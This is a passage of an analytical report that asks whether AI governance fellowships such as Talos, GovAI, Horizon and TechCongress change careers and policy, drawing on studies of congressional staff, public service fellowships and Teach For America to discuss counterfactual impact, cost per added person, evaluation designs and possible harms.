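Research on ordinary congressional staff offers some indirect evidence that people in these jobs affect policy. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) uses employment records to find members who had employed the same aide in different Congresses. It tests whether those members behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict.

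Members of Congress who shared senior staff, such as a chief of staff or legislative director, were more alike in how effectively they moved bills through Congress. When Montgomery and Nyhan included policy staff, such as legislative assistants, in the analysis, that link was no longer clear, but a link between sharing staff and voting alike appeared. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior staff negotiate with other offices and party leaders, while policy staff advise on the hundreds of votes that a member has little time to study.

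A fellow's job is closer to that of the policy staff. If the results apply to fellows, a fellow is more likely to influence how a member votes on a technical question than how many of the member's bills pass.

That is far from certain, since the study covered salaried staff, and many fellows leave after a year. Members who share staff may also vote alike because they hire aides from colleagues who already think as they do. Montgomery and Nyhan adjusted for many differences between members, but could have missed some. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, members who shared staff did not consistently vote alike. Becoming more like a colleague is also not necessarily an improvement, because an aide can pass on bad habits as well as good ones.

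Experience may matter as well as contacts. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites research by McCrain that found that members whose staff had more total experience tended to be more effective. This may be because effective members attract experienced people. But if experience does help, keeping one good fellow for five years could be more valuable than hosting five fellows for a year each.

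### Who would have entered anyway

The best evidence on whether fellowships change careers comes from programmes outside AI. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (2025), Linos, Sciepura and Wall studied 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public service fellowships, including the Presidential Management Fellows. The finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. Linos and colleagues used public professional profiles to track people's jobs for up to ten years before they applied and nine years afterwards. They compared the change in government employment between the two groups, which removes any difference between them that stayed constant over time.

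In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years. This is strong evidence that a fellowship can do more than select people already heading for government. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the findings suggest access is a bigger obstacle than motivation. If she is right, fellowships may matter even more now that the Presidential Management Fellows programme has closed.

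A raw retention rate can mislead, because 57% of the finalists in the same study who missed out also worked in government at some point. In *Congressional Letter*, more than 500 Presidential Management Fellows and alumni asked Congress to restore their programme and reported that 87% of fellows had moved into permanent government jobs. If the 30-point effect applied to them, about 57 of every 100 fellows would have been in government anyway, and only 30 of the 87 who stayed, or roughly a third, would be there because of the fellowship.

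The estimate could still be too high. Some finalists had won a place but never found a host, possibly because employers saw weaknesses that would also have hurt the finalists' careers later. The results may also not carry over to AI fellowships, particularly those that place people in think tanks.

A donor also needs to know who would have taken the fellow's job otherwise, and what the fellow would have done instead. Someone who enters AI policy because of a fellowship may displace an equally good candidate. This matters less where posts stay empty, as they sometimes do at the EU's AI Office, and more where hundreds of people apply.

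### What each added person costs

Talos's cost for each person who enters the field depends heavily on these assumptions. If 70% of its 50 or so fellows a year do so, its projected 2026 budget of €2.5 million works out to about €71,000 for each of those 35 people.

If half of those 35 would have entered anyway, Talos adds 17.5 people, at about €143,000 each. That share is an assumption. If only a fifth would have entered anyway, the cost per added person falls to about €89,000, and if four-fifths would have, it rises to about €357,000. Using the 30-point effect from the American fellowships instead gives 15 added people, at about €167,000 each.

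These figures probably overstate the cost of the fellowship, because the budget also pays for the programme for senior people and the alumni network. But they don't account for displacement. If half of the 17.5 added people took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, Talos would have expanded the workforce by fewer than nine people, at about €286,000 each.

How long people stay in the field matters just as much. At €143,000 per added person, each year of work costs €28,600 if the person stays for five years and €143,000 if they leave after one. A donor would therefore learn more from Talos's retention after five years than from a more precise figure for the first job.

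The same method makes Horizon look expensive. A twelve-month placement costs up to $153,000, so a 30-point effect would mean a cost of up to about $510,000 per added person, excluding selection and training. But the host also gets a year of full-time work from each fellow, including those who would have entered policy anyway, and a fair comparison would value that work separately. GovAI's cost is harder to estimate because the $11.9 million it spent in 2025 also paid for research.

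### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

A programme could measure its effect by following the applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out. *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas for two years. From 2007, Teach For America gave each finalist a score and set a threshold for admission. Finalists just above and just below the threshold are likely to be very similar, except that those above it get an offer. If their later lives differ sharply, the offer is the most likely reason.

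Researchers must adjust for people who turn down an offer. If scoring above the cutoff for an offer raises the chance of doing a fellowship from 0 to 80%, and the chance of having a policy job two years later by 24 percentage points, the effect of the fellowship is 24 divided by 0.8, or 30 percentage points. This estimate applies to people who took part because of the offer.

Mo and Conn had data on 120,417 finalists and survey responses from more than 32,000 applicants. They found that taking part made people more likely to see the American economic and political system as unfair and reduced their prejudice towards the groups they served. They measured beliefs, not careers, but a year in a defence office or a safety think tank could also change what a fellow thinks about AI, so a survey of fellows' views at entry may soon be out of date.

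Survey responses may also come mainly from people who liked the programme. Among the main cohorts in Mo and Conn, about 34% of former participants started the survey, compared with 24% of other applicants. An AI governance programme could instead look up people's jobs in public profiles, as Linos and colleagues did, and use a survey only to fill gaps.

A study of an AI fellowship could use a smaller sample than Mo and Conn's if the fellowship had a large effect. Suppose 70% of fellows enter the field, but only 40% would have done so without the programme. A simple randomised comparison would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regression discontinuity typically needs three to four times as many people, or roughly 125 to 170 on each side of the cutoff score, because it must separate the effect of the offer from that of a higher score.

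GovAI expected about 100 fellows in 2026, so it could reach that number in two years if it measured each applicant's distance from the admission cutoff in their own round and pooled the results. Talos would need about three years. If the true effect were only 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70%, the study would need at least 1,000 people on each side of the cutoff, which would take GovAI more than ten years. Programmes could pool their data, but only if they agreed on what counts as a job in the field.

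The method also requires assessors to finalise scores before they argue about borderline cases. If they raise a favourite's score to get her in, the people just above and just below the cutoff are no longer alike. Programmes that let mentors or hosts choose among finalists would struggle to meet this condition. They could instead hold a lottery for their last few places. A programme that drew ten names from 20 equally good finalists in each round would have 50 people with places and 50 without after five rounds, enough to detect the 30-point effect.

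No AI policy programme seems to have published either kind of comparison. Such comparisons are hard to interpret partly because many rejected applicants will join a similar fellowship. If the applicants GovAI narrowly rejected went to IAPS and did as well as GovAI's fellows, GovAI's measured effect would be close to zero, even though the two programmes together might have changed many careers. That estimate would still help a donor decide whether to fund another place at GovAI.

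### Possible harms

A fellowship can do harm by drawing people away from more valuable work. In the study of public service fellowships, finalists who were not selected were more likely than fellows to work in education or academia (by 12 percentage points), professional services (by 7 points) and the private sector (by 6 points). If AI fellowships have a similar pattern, they result in some teaching and research not being done. A laboratory may easily replace a recent graduate, but a senior safety researcher who supervises three juniors is hard to replace, and the technical field could lose more than one person's work if she leaves.

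Rejected applicants also give up time. If each of GovAI's 18,000 applications in 2025 took two hours, applicants spent 36,000 hours, or about 20 working years, competing for 81 places. A short eligibility quiz before the main form could save much of this time.

A capable fellow can also help pass a bad law. If Raji is right that licensing would protect the leading AI firms, a fellow who drafted a licensing law well would make the damage harder to undo. Programmes that claim credit for good laws should therefore also record the policies that failed or that their alumni later regretted, because a list of accomplishments alone will always make a programme look beneficial.

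Free fellows might make Congress less willing to pay for its own experts. TechCongress hopes instead that useful fellows will convince offices to create permanent technology posts. Thirty-five of its fellows have become staff, which gives this some support, but some may have filled existing posts. Of the five who moved in 2025, two took jobs as legislative assistants covering subjects such as trade and telecommunications, and these may have been ordinary vacancies. TechCongress could test this by counting the technology posts that offices fund themselves before and after hosting a fellow, and comparing the change with that in similar offices that never hosted one.
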